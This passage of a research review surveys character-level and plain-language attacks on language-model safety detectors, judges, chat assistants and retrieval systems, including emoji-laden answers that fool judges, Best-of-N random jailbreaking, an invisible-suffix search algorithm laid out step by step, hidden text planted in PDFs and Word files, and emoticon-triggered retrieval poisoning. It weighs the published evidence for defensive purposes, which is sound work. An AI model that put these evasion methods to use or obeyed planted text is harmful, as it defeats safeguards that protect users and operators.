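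Azure's service doesn't reveal its confidence scores, so it is hard to tell which words most influence its decisions. The team therefore chose which words to alter using Protect AI v2, whose scores anyone can read, and sent the altered prompts to Azure. This raised Deep Word Bug's success rate on injections from 63.66% to 67.44% but slightly lowered Pruthi's. On jailbreaks, the paper reports relative improvements of up to 33%, but the largest came from TextBugger getting twelve prompts past Azure instead of nine.

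A detector that resists one approach may do badly against the other. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 2.76% of injections when averaged over the eight programs, but 70.44% for the twelve character techniques. Protect AI v2 missed 67.87% for the programs and 20.26% for the character techniques.

In *TokenBreak* (2025), Evans and colleagues attacked detectors by adding letters to words. The attack depends on the detector's tokenizer, so a result from one detector may not hold for another that splits words differently.

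### Detectors that check the answer

A detector can also examine what the main model writes. Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, which scores the answer and blocks it if the score is too high. The user can't edit the answer before the judge receives it. Wei, Liu and Erichson (2024), in *Emoji Attack*, got around this by adding a harmless example with emojis inserted into its text to the jailbreak prompt. The main model copied the style, and the emojis in its harmful answer broke words into unfamiliar tokens.

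GPT-3.5 generated answers to 552 jailbreak prompts that had already worked, and ten judges checked the answers with and without emojis. On average, the judges flagged 62.4% of the answers without emojis and 50.4% of those with them. The rate for ShieldLM, an open judge, fell from 58.3% to 25%, and GPT-4's rate fell from 84.1% to 77.5%. The reasoning model DeepSeek flagged slightly more answers when they had emojis.

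These figures may mix two effects. The main model wrote a new answer each time, and a playful, emoji-filled answer might have been less harmful as well as harder to classify. Wei and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by inserting emojis into 1,432 fixed harmful responses. Four open judges flagged an average of 83% of the unaltered responses. Splitting words with a space reduced that to 60%, and placing emojis at the positions most likely to distort the text reduced it to 36%.

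In the cleaner test, none of the four commercial judges got worse: GPT-4, Gemini and Claude flagged at least as many responses as before, and GPT-3.5 rose from 58.3% to 87.7%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had seen similar material in training, so only the new jailbreak answers could fool them. It is equally possible that the jailbreak answers had changed. The evidence that inserted emojis make a judge's classification worse is strong for the open models and weak for the commercial ones.

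### Newer detectors

Hackett's detectors date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since begun to train detectors on altered text, including one described in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026). Over three training runs, that detector's F1 score for harmful text averaged 0.938 on clean text and 0.844 on altered text. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a score of 1 means there were none.

Random capital letters raised the detector's miss rate on harmful requests from 4.1% to 13.6% and its false positive rate from 1.6% to 19.3%, even though its training data contained 6,163 examples with random capitals. The training data also included thousands of examples with zero-width characters and with numbers in place of letters, but the developers' robustness test included neither. The 0.844 result therefore doesn't directly measure how well the detector handles two of the techniques that worked in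 2025.

Mashaido and Das (*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, 2026) report that several BERT-family detectors almost perfectly classified prompts that combined homoglyphs, zero-width characters, and punctuation or emoji noise. These detectors did much better than the Meta and Vijil detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested. Mashaido and Das still consider the BERT-family detectors fragile because their internal representations of clean and altered prompts almost overlap, with a smallest margin of 1.02. The small margin is a reason to look for further attacks, but it doesn't measure how often attacks evade the detectors or show that an attacker can find a usable prompt that crosses it.

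The choice of test prompts can make any detector look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the detectors tested. It correctly classified 91% of prompts from public collections, but only 34% of the 145 prompts written for the study. This gap suggests that good results on published attacks may partly reflect training on the same or similar material. The new prompts were not specifically character-level, but the same problem could affect tests that use published character techniques.

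At its default setting, the small, fast detector in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught all 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64 and all 60 that carried a string of seemingly random tokens. It caught none of 60 attacks from DrAttack, a method that restructures the request but leaves it readable. The paper attributes the detector's successes to its ability to retain the meaning of a request despite the noise. That explanation is less convincing for Base64, because the detector could flag every sample just by recognising that the text is encoded.

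Some newer guards check an agent's next action instead of classifying a piece of text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 of them on 1,220 recorded steps from agents that handled banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Each guard received the user's request, the history so far and the agent's next action, and had to allow or block the action. One condition added typing errors to 8% of the eligible words in the user's request and kept everything else identical.

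Typing errors were one of six English rewordings of the user's request. None changed a general-purpose guard's verdicts by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond a control in which only the spacing differed. Four guards trained specifically for agents were less stable, averaging 1.3 to 3.5 points across the rewordings. These results are encouraging for users who type badly, but they don't measure evasion because the hostile text stayed the same throughout. One of the most stable guards, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability shows only that it ignored the request.

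An action-based guard could in principle make character tricks less useful, because an unauthorised payment is the same action whether the instruction behind it used plain letters or homoglyphs. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with character-level changes to the hostile text in the agent's history.

### Attacks in plain language

Detectors also miss many attacks that contain no unusual characters. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection. Protect AI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of document injections that merely redirected the model, for example by telling it to answer in another language. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. All three missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks.

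Even when no characters are altered, a detector's miss rate depends heavily on the prompts tested. Protect AI v2 missed 55% of the unaltered direct injections in Biswas's collection and about 16% in Hackett's, even though Biswas set a very low threshold, which should make the detector flag more text than usual. Any estimate of how much altering characters raises the miss rate therefore applies only to the collection of prompts used to measure it. An attacker whose prompts already get past the detector has little to gain from altering them.

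Biswas traced the misses on documents to the detectors' reliance on wording. Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to harmful content, and an instruction to change the output format contains none. Protect AI v2 was sensitive to the surrounding text, giving harmlessly worded instructions an average attack score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. Adding 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction lowered the score to 0.007, while the same amount of neutral padding left it at 0.600, so length wasn't the cause. Ordinary email text thus hid the instruction from this detector better than most visible character techniques could.

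Other plain-language attacks don't look like instructions to override anything. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. In one email the clause falsely claimed authority, for instance by stating that company policy had already authorised the email assistant to send a reply, and in the other it made a neutral request. They used AUROC to measure how well Meta's two detectors separated the versions. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

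This was a harder task than the one Meta built the detectors for. The detectors received only the email, but whether such an email is an attack depends on what the user has authorised. Cleaning up the characters doesn't add that information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also built an automated attacker that kept revising the false context it presented to an email assistant. It succeeded 96.7% of the time, while fixed attacks had worked on the same assistant less than 1% of the time.

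## Attacks typed by the user into a chat assistant

A user who attacks a chat assistant can read every reply and try again after a refusal. Most experiments in this setting test jailbreaks, in which the user alters the characters of a harmful request, hoping that the model will still understand it but won't refuse. Researchers usually send these prompts straight to the model, so most results don't account for any detector that a deployed assistant may have.

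The three main kinds of attack demand very different things of the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker needs from the model | Effort per request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | Nothing | One rewritten prompt |
| Optimised invisible suffix | The probability of the answer's first token | At least 10,000 evaluations |
| Repeated random variation | The text of each reply | Up to 10,000 prompts |

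### Fixed transformations

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, tested seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The study started from ten prompts on subjects such as hate speech and privacy violations and rewrote them in fifteen ways, for a stated total of more than 2,800 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the output violated the model's safety policies or followed the attacker's instruction despite a safety rule. These are the success rates in percent:

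| Model | Invisible and control characters | Homoglyphs | Reordered or split words | Encodings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 92 | 84 | 90 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82 | 86 | 86 | 60 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84 | 80 | 70 | 78 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56 | 56 | 72 | 72 | 64.0 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52 | 42 | 44 | 94 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28 | 26 | 66 | 40 | 40.0 |
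| gpt-oss 20B | 4 | 10 | 32 | 28 | 18.5 |

Across the seven models, inserting zero-width characters worked 54.2% of the time, and swapping in letters from other scripts worked 58.7% of the time. Excluding encodings such as Base64 and hexadecimal, each model's average success rate still ranged from about 15% for gpt-oss to 84% for Mistral.

These rates don't show how much the altered characters contributed, because Sarabamoun reports no results for the ten prompts unaltered. The omission matters most for Mistral. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which also covers seven open models, Mistral 7B gave at least a partial answer to 46% of harmful requests made directly and 72% of obfuscated ones. Much of Mistral's 85.5% may therefore come from requests it would have answered without the altered characters. The other six models in that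 study answered at most 4% of direct requests, so a missing control would distort their results less.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Sarabamoun used keywords, pattern matching and automatic toxicity scores, and checked only unclear cases by hand. The 2026 study scored the same answers in several ways, with very different results. Obfuscation succeeded 62.3% of the time if partial answers counted, but only 7.1% of the answers were rated harmful. Across all attack types in the study, rule-based scoring counted 40.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as successes, while the main judge rated 0.4% harmful.

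A model may also fail to refuse because it hasn't understood the request. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues sent ten harmful requests in Base64 to 14 models between April and June 2025 and reported a success rate of 0.46. That rate counts unclear and unrelated replies as successes, including those from three models that couldn't decode Base64 and wrote about something else. One of the three was Mistral 7B, against which encodings had a 90% success rate in Sarabamoun's table.

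Some of Sarabamoun's numbers are also inconsistent. All 28 rates in the table above, excluding the averages, are even whole percentages. Running 50 attempts per cell would produce this pattern, but would total 1,400 attempts, half the stated number. The paper also reports that reordering was the most effective technique for disturbing word structure, at 64.9%, and that techniques in this group ranged from 45% to 65%. But the table gives the group's average as 64.9% too, and an average can't equal the highest value unless all the values are the same.

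The difference between models still holds up, because all of them were scored the same way. Attacks using invisible and control characters were scored as successful 84% of the time on one model and 4% on another, a gap too wide to be explained by the small set of ten prompts and the crude scorer alone. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did far better than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek models.

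A user can also persuade the model to write its answer in altered characters. In 2024, Daniel and Pal told Claude 3 Sonnet that they had a disability and could read only circled letters. The model had refused to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), but it disclosed part of it when it wrote in circled letters. A customised version of GPT-4 leaked its instructions in hollow mathematical letters. These are individual examples without success rates, and the appeal to a disability may have mattered as much as the alphabet.

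### Invisible suffixes found by search

The attack in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* tunes invisible characters to one model, unlike a fixed transformation, which is the same for every model. A program searches for a sequence of variation selectors (800, or 1,200 for Llama 3.1) that makes the model likely to open its answer with a word such as "Sure" or "Here", because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue that way.

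The search is a form of trial and error:

1. The program starts with a random suffix and a target opening word.
2. It replaces ten neighbouring selectors at a random position.
3. It keeps the change if the target word has become more probable as the first token of the answer.
4. After 10,000 such steps, it checks whether the model gives a harmful answer.
5. Suffixes and opening words that succeeded become the starting points for the questions that failed, for up to five rounds.

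The jailbreak test used 50 harmful questions and four older open models. A jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the answer ten out of ten for harmfulness. A prompt injection test used a similar search, with 50 samples and a suffix of 400 selectors. Each cell gives the success rates with no suffix, a random invisible suffix and an optimised one.

| Model | Jailbreak: none / random / optimised | Injection: none / random / optimised |
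|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% / 16% / 100% | 0% / 56% / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% / 2% / 98% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 0% / 80% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% / 28% / 100% | 12% / 38% / 100% |

The controls make this much better evidence than Sarabamoun's averages. Random selectors did little to the two Llama models, so the search must account for nearly all of the effect there. However, each optimised prompt was sampled several times. Vicuna usually gave a harmful answer within three samples, Llama 2 and Mistral within ten, and Llama 3.1 needed more. The comparison is fair only if the unaltered questions were sampled as many times.

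Step 3 is the obstacle in practice. A chat window shows text but not probabilities, so the attacker needs a model that runs on their own hardware or a service that returns the probability of the target word. The search also takes a lot of computation. A question that succeeds only in the third round has taken at least 30,000 evaluations. With about 3,200 invisible tokens in each prompt, that is nearly 100 million tokens for one question. Many of the successes on the two Llama models came in the second to fourth rounds.

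An attacker might instead find a suffix on an open model and paste it into a commercial assistant. The paper tested only the four open models, but *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for visible suffixes on commercial models. These suffixes came from GCG, an older program that uses a model's internals to construct a string of gibberish. With repeated queries, they succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, 15% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4. Some chat software may also delete the characters of an invisible suffix before the model receives them.

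The 100% injection results came from tests in which the user asked the model to classify the sentiment of a passage. The passage contained a visible instruction to ignore that task and say whether a message was spam. The invisible suffix only strengthened this instruction and carried none of its own. The search also favored suffixes that made "Spam" the likely first word, so a model that answered "Spam" may have switched to the attacker's task, or the suffix may just have made it produce that word. Testing messages whose correct label was "not spam" would help to separate these explanations.

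The experiment shows that a suffix of invisible characters can control the first word of these models' answers, which is enough to corrupt a classifier that outputs only one word. It is weaker evidence that such a suffix could make a model carry out a longer injected task. An attacker who plants text for someone else's assistant also rarely has access to that assistant's output probabilities.

### Trying again with random changes

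The third kind of attack tries random changes to a request until one works, without using probabilities or a clever search. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues scrambled letters within words, capitalised letters at random and replaced some characters with others. For each of 159 harmful requests, they sent a model one altered version after another until it gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete. A model screened the answers, and people reviewed every one it flagged.

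The table shows the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded.

| Tries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unaltered | 0.6% | not given | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 50% | 11–15% |
| 500 | 56% | 68% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 89% | 50% |

The range for Gemini follows from the paper's statement that 22% to 30% of successes on Gemini models came within the first 100 tries. In the row for 500 tries, the paper's text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude. These figures are probably swapped, because a smooth curve through each model's other results gives about 69% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude.

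A hundred tries on GPT-4o cost $9. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defence that was strong for its time. All of these models are now old, so the percentages matter less than how success grows with the number of tries.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants for each model. For GPT-4o, −log(ASR) falls from 0.69 at 100 tries to 0.12 at 10,000, which gives b ≈ 0.39, so every tenfold increase in tries divides −log(ASR) by about 2.4. The success rate rises by less and less with each additional try, but under the formula it still approaches 100%. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

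The slow growth comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, and the tries are independent, the expected success rate after N tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all requests. Easy requests succeed within a few tries and the rest take much longer. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues replicated the character attack on Gemma 2 9B, where 4.28% of individual tries succeeded. If every request had the same 4.28% chance per try, 98.7% of requests would have succeeded within 100 tries, but only 62% did.

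Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the growth isn't a true power law. In experiments on small open models, the exponent rose steadily with the number of tries, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. In Biroli's alternative model, each request has its own barrier and each alteration adds a random one. Fitted to at most 100 tries, this model predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. A power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

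Most of Biroli's runs added noise to the model's numerical representation of the words, although a smaller check with altered characters gave the same structure. The original study's forecasts erred in the same direction, coming out too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. A defender who extrapolates a power law from a short test may therefore underestimate how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

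Repeated attempts also magnify scoring errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 tries per request it will have flagged at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Biroli had people check answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Human review was therefore essential to the result reported by Hughes and colleagues. The review may also have led them to understate some models' weakness, because a false alarm could end the attempts on a request before any succeeded.

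How much of the success is due to the characters, and how much to asking again and again? Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Hughes and colleagues resent the unaltered requests 500 times as a control. Altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often as unaltered ones on two of the three models in the table and 22 times as often on the third. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 100 tries at each:

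| What the attacker sent | No defence | Self-check by the model | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same plain request | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Randomly altered characters | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Different paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |

Persistence alone succeeded on 52 of the 100 requests, and altering the characters added 37. The self-check, a published defence called SAGE, asks the model to assess the request before answering. It stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds, and altered characters did slightly worse against it than plain text. Against the detector, Llama Guard 3, altered characters succeeded on 11 more requests than plain text, but paraphrases succeeded on far more than either.

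The detector column also shows that many altered versions got past the detector but failed against the model behind it. At least one version evaded Llama Guard 3 for 53 of the 100 requests, and only 16 requests ended in a harmful answer.

Even successful attacks depend partly on luck. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent altered prompts that had already worked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time, GPT-4o 24% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. They found no pattern in which alterations worked for which requests. A successful prompt is therefore unreliable for other people to reuse, though the original attacker needs it to work only once.

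### Results on current frontier models

Few published tests cover character-level attacks on current frontier chat models, and the best of them mixes several techniques. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It applied six fixed transformations to each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

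The transformations succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). Only one of the six, a group of character ciphers, is close to a character-level attack. The others are Base64, splitting the request into parts, worked examples, role-play and a request for an encyclopedia article. Franco doesn't break down the successes by transformation, but even if they all came from the ciphers, the ciphers would have worked on 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5. The true rates could be a little higher, because the judges reviewed only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged.

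Attacks in ordinary language succeeded much more often on the same models. One method has a second language model write many versions of a request, drop the weak ones and refine the promising ones based on the target model's replies. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. The evidence strongly supports this for fixed transformations tried once on these two models.

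Tests on other companies' models show similar results. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models' robustness from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. On the Cipher attack, GPT-4o scores 65, while Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 all score between 96 and 100. The open model gpt-oss 20B, the most robust in Sarabamoun's test, scores 91. On PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request after each refusal, Gemini 3 scores only 20 and Grok 4.1 scores 38.

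Character substitution can still be part of a larger attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) lists 28 jailbreaks, including one that replaces Latin letters with obscure Unicode symbols and wraps the request in a dialogue between fictional characters. That jailbreak came from a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Because it combines two techniques, its inclusion doesn't show that the symbols would work alone.

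The largest gap concerns repeated random variation. Biroli tested only open models, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Franco tried each fixed transformation only once per request. A low success rate on one try is weak evidence of the rate over many tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of unaltered requests on the first attempt, but it answered 41% within 100 altered attempts.

Franco's figure for Opus 4.8 is consistent with a similarly wide range of success rates over repeated tries. If random character changes had the same average chance of success per try, 0.17%, then 100 tries at each request would succeed on between 0.2% of requests (if a few always succeed and the rest never do) and 16% (if all are equally difficult). Only a test that repeats attempts on the same requests can narrow the range.

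## Attacks planted in documents for retrieval systems

An attacker can plant a document for a retrieval system by editing a wiki page or sending a company a file, but may never find out what happened to it. Software the attacker doesn't control extracts the text and splits it into passages. A first search compares the passages with a user's question and keeps perhaps ten or a hundred of them. A reranker sorts those more carefully, and the language model receives about five. A planted passage can fail at any of these steps, which together make up "delivery", the first factor in the chain of four probabilities.

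### What text extraction adds and loses

An attacker doesn't need unusual characters to hide text from readers while leaving it in the file. *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (2024) pointed out that PDF and HTML have many transparent elements that can hold an extra passage. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, concentrated on data loaders, the programs that read files into a retrieval system. What an attacker can hide depends on the type of file:

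| File type | What the reader doesn't see | What the model can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Word document | Text formatted as hidden | The hidden text, as ordinary content |
| PDF | Invisible text, or letters that a doctored font draws as other letters | The stored letters |
| Web page | Comments and visually suppressed elements | The comments, if the system passes on the raw source |

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word compliance report containing a false claim that a vendor held a security certification. The claim was formatted so that Word didn't display it, but two common extraction programs, markitdown and python-docx, output it as part of the report. The model then can't tell the claim from the visible text, and the attacker doesn't have to give the model any instruction.

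Extraction can also lose text that readers see. In another example from the same paper, the footer of a manual gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor that processes only the main body drops the footer, so the model's summary omits the limit.

*CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes the font attack as a mismatch between the displayed shapes and the extracted characters. The attack resembles a homoglyph attack but gives the attacker more freedom, because a doctored font can draw any letter as any other. The reader can therefore see one sentence while the model receives an unrelated one, both in ordinary letters. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) adds that a PDF can mislead a model without any hidden text, because the extractor may produce text that differs from the page the user inspected.

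In formats that can hide ordinary text, invisible characters are often a weaker choice than hidden text. Models read ordinary letters far more reliably, and few invisible characters survived the PDF test by Li and colleagues. Attackers have more reason to use invisible characters in plain text files, which have no formatting to hide ordinary text.

After extraction, the software cuts the text into passages. According to *Confundo* (2026), designers of earlier attacks often overlooked this step, which can break a planted text into fragments. An instruction cut in half may reach the model without its beginning or not reach it at all. Long encodings such as zero-width binary are more likely to be cut. Some systems use overlapping passages, which unintentionally makes a planted instruction more likely to stay whole. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) uses overlapping passages and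 can also strip zero-width characters and convert some lookalike characters before the search begins.

### How many planted documents reach the model

Many tests of document attacks skip the search and give the planted text directly to the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skipping the search matters, using Amazon product listings and seven published attacks that try to get a product into a shopping assistant's recommendations. None of the seven works by altering characters, but the results are still relevant to character-level attacks because those also change the text that the search and the reranker have to match.

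The team tested each attack on products that the reranker had originally ranked tenth. It added the attack text, re-indexed the collection and ran the whole system. The first search kept ten products, the reranker passed the top five to the model, and the model recommended three. Without an attack, a product ranked tenth would never have reached the model. An attack succeeded if the product was among the three recommended.

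The team ran each experiment twice, once with a keyword search, which scores the words a query and a listing share, and once with an embedding search, which converts both into lists of numbers and compares the lists. The table averages the two results. Its last column gives the success rate when the team guaranteed that the initial search would find the product.

| Attack | Found by search | Reached the model | Recommended | Recommended, search guaranteed |
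|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE, fake reasoning | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| CORE, fake review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| SRP | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| STS | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

On average, about 80% of the attacked listings passed the first search. Listings with the override text, a fixed passage telling the model to follow the attacker's instructions, did worst, at 59%. This text has nothing to do with the product, so it dilutes the words and meaning that the search matches. When listings were guaranteed to pass the first search, 69% of those with the override text reached the model. If the two steps were independent, 59% of 69%, or 41%, would have reached it in the full system, but only 20.5% did. Multiplying success rates from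 separate tests is therefore unsafe, because the steps can depend on each other.

In the CORE and TAP attacks, a second language model writes persuasive text and revises it based on the target's answers. The CORE version with fake reasoning is the only one that worked better in the full system than when its text was guaranteed to be retrieved. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises its search ranking.

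SRP, RAF and STS use the model's internals to build about 30 tokens of text, much as the optimised suffixes against chat assistants do. Yin and colleagues describe these attacks as collapsing in the full system, where their success rates were 2% or less. However, the attacks had hardly worked even when the listings were guaranteed to get through the search. The first search removed about a quarter of these listings, and the reranker placed nearly all the rest below the top five. An invisible suffix tuned to the final model might fail in the same way, because the tuning would not raise the listing's rank.

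Prompt Guard 2, the Meta detector that Biswas tested, caught most listings with the fixed override text but almost none of those altered by CORE or TAP. The CORE and TAP attacks, which used ordinary language, were also the ones that survived the search best.

The experiment used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and recommender, and the team chose it partly because it is easy to attack. A real shop would also rank products by sales and ratings, which are harder to forge. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to other systems. Attacks that fail because the document never reaches the model are a more general problem, since any edit to a document can change its rank.

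### Typos in documents and in questions

The first search is a particular obstacle for character-level attacks. A keyword search treats a word with one Cyrillic letter as a different word unless the software converts the letter first. An embedding search receives the broken tokens, which can change the vector for the whole passage. An attacker who wants the search to return the document would therefore alter only the words that don't match the question.

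Other attackers want to suppress a true document. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) describes GARAG, a program that adds small typing errors to documents containing the right answer. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging versions and varies them further. The altered documents impaired both the search and the model's ability to answer from the results. Lower rates of alteration posed a greater threat, perhaps because the search still finds a lightly altered document, which can then mislead the model. GARAG showed early on that a character-level attack on a retrieval system needs neither an instruction nor a false statement, but the search programs and models it attacked are from 2024 or earlier.

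In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) simulated users' typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 10% or 25% of the words in each question. Keyword search withstood the errors better than embedding search. Although keyword search needs exact matches, a misspelled word only drops out of the score, and the other words still count.

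The misspellings affected the language models less than the search. Three models given the correct documents along with the misspelled question mostly recovered, especially at the 10% level. In the one combination of search and model where the stages were compared, most of the damage that could be traced to one stage came from the search. On questions that people had typed into Google, changes in the final answers had a correlation with changes in the search results of 0.35 at the 10% level and 0.40 at 25%. Their correlation with changes in the model's performance on the correct documents was only 0.06 and 0.03.

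### One emoticon in the question and in the planted text

An attacker can also exploit the fragility of embedding search to promote a document. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added emoticons such as :-) to questions and planted texts. They planted five texts in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the search returned five results for each question. When a question contained the same emoticon as the planted texts, those unrelated texts took nearly all five places, and the models then gave the attacker's answer about 94% to 100% of the time. The search returned none of the planted texts for questions without an emoticon.

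These near-perfect results came from putting four copies of an emoticon at the beginning and four at the end of both the question and the planted text. A single emoticon at the beginning was almost as effective with Contriever, a widely used search model from 2021. Planted texts then took at least 92% of the places in every collection, and two emoticons raised this to 100% in nearly all of them. Emoticons placed only at the end did not work.

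Zhou and colleagues think the attack works because emoticons are rare in training data, so they pull the numbers representing a question away from its meaning and towards a small region shared by other texts with the same emoticon. Their plots support this, since questions on many subjects collapsed into one tight cluster when they contained the emoticon. The team adds that an emoticon at the beginning moves every later word to a new position. This second explanation fits Contriever, which numbers positions from the start of the text. It fits the larger search models in the study less well, because they mainly encode the distance between words, yet they were even more vulnerable.

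This attack works only when a question contains the exact emoticon the attacker chose. In a test that paired seven emoticons with each other, every mismatched pair retrieved essentially none of the planted texts. If one question in 10,000 began with the chosen emoticon, the attack could affect at most about one answer in 10,000. An attacker can cover more emoticons by planting five texts for each, and about 83% of the 96 emoticons tested worked nearly every time.

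The emoticon attack looks like a weak way to mislead ordinary users. Zhou and colleagues argue that people type emoticons into search engines, often by copying them from social media, and that attackers could look up the most popular ones in the Unicode Consortium's yearly statistics. But those statistics cover emoji, the small coloured pictures, which were much less effective than emoticons in the team's test. The paper's sample question also has its emoticon at the end, where the attack failed.

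The attack is more plausible if the attacker also writes the query. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that assesses the security of submitted code by retrieving similar examples. Someone who has planted a reassuring example could put the matching emoticon in a comment at the top of the submitted code. The attack then doesn't depend on an ordinary user typing the emoticon, which rarely happens.

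Rewording the question before the search removes the emoticon, and the success rate fell to 0% when Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this. The defence is slow because each question needs five rewordings and five searches. The main experiments also had no reranker. A reranker that scores the question and passage together might rank text on an unrelated subject lower, but it might also rank the passage higher because of the shared emoticon. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

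### Small edits aimed at the reranker

Rerankers stop many attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried six older attacks on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Explicit instructions to give a wrong answer succeeded 67.2% of the time without a reranker and 2.4% with one. The team had trained the reranker only on harmless documents. They also describe appending the user's question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage a planted text gains by quoting the question. That step may account for part of the drop.

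This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, whose reranker promoted the attacked listings, but the two teams used different kinds of reranker. Yin's was a general language model that received ten listings and wrote out a new order, so a listing could persuade or instruct it. Yang's two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, are small models that only score each passage for relevance. They can't follow instructions, but an attacker can still look for characters that raise the score.

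The team's attack, P³A, does this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a short paragraph that presents the wrong answer as fact, in the tone of an encyclopedia. The attacker puts the target question in front of it.
2. A program inserts a space at one position after another, leaving the wrong answer itself alone, and records how the reranker's score changes.
3. At the 100 most sensitive positions, the program tries inserting and replacing characters. It uses the reranker's gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes, to select promising versions.
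4. It combines the best edits over several rounds and stops when the score reaches a preset level or no longer improves.

The first step alone is a separate attack called P²A. It needs no access to the system, which makes it a good control for measuring the effect of the characters.

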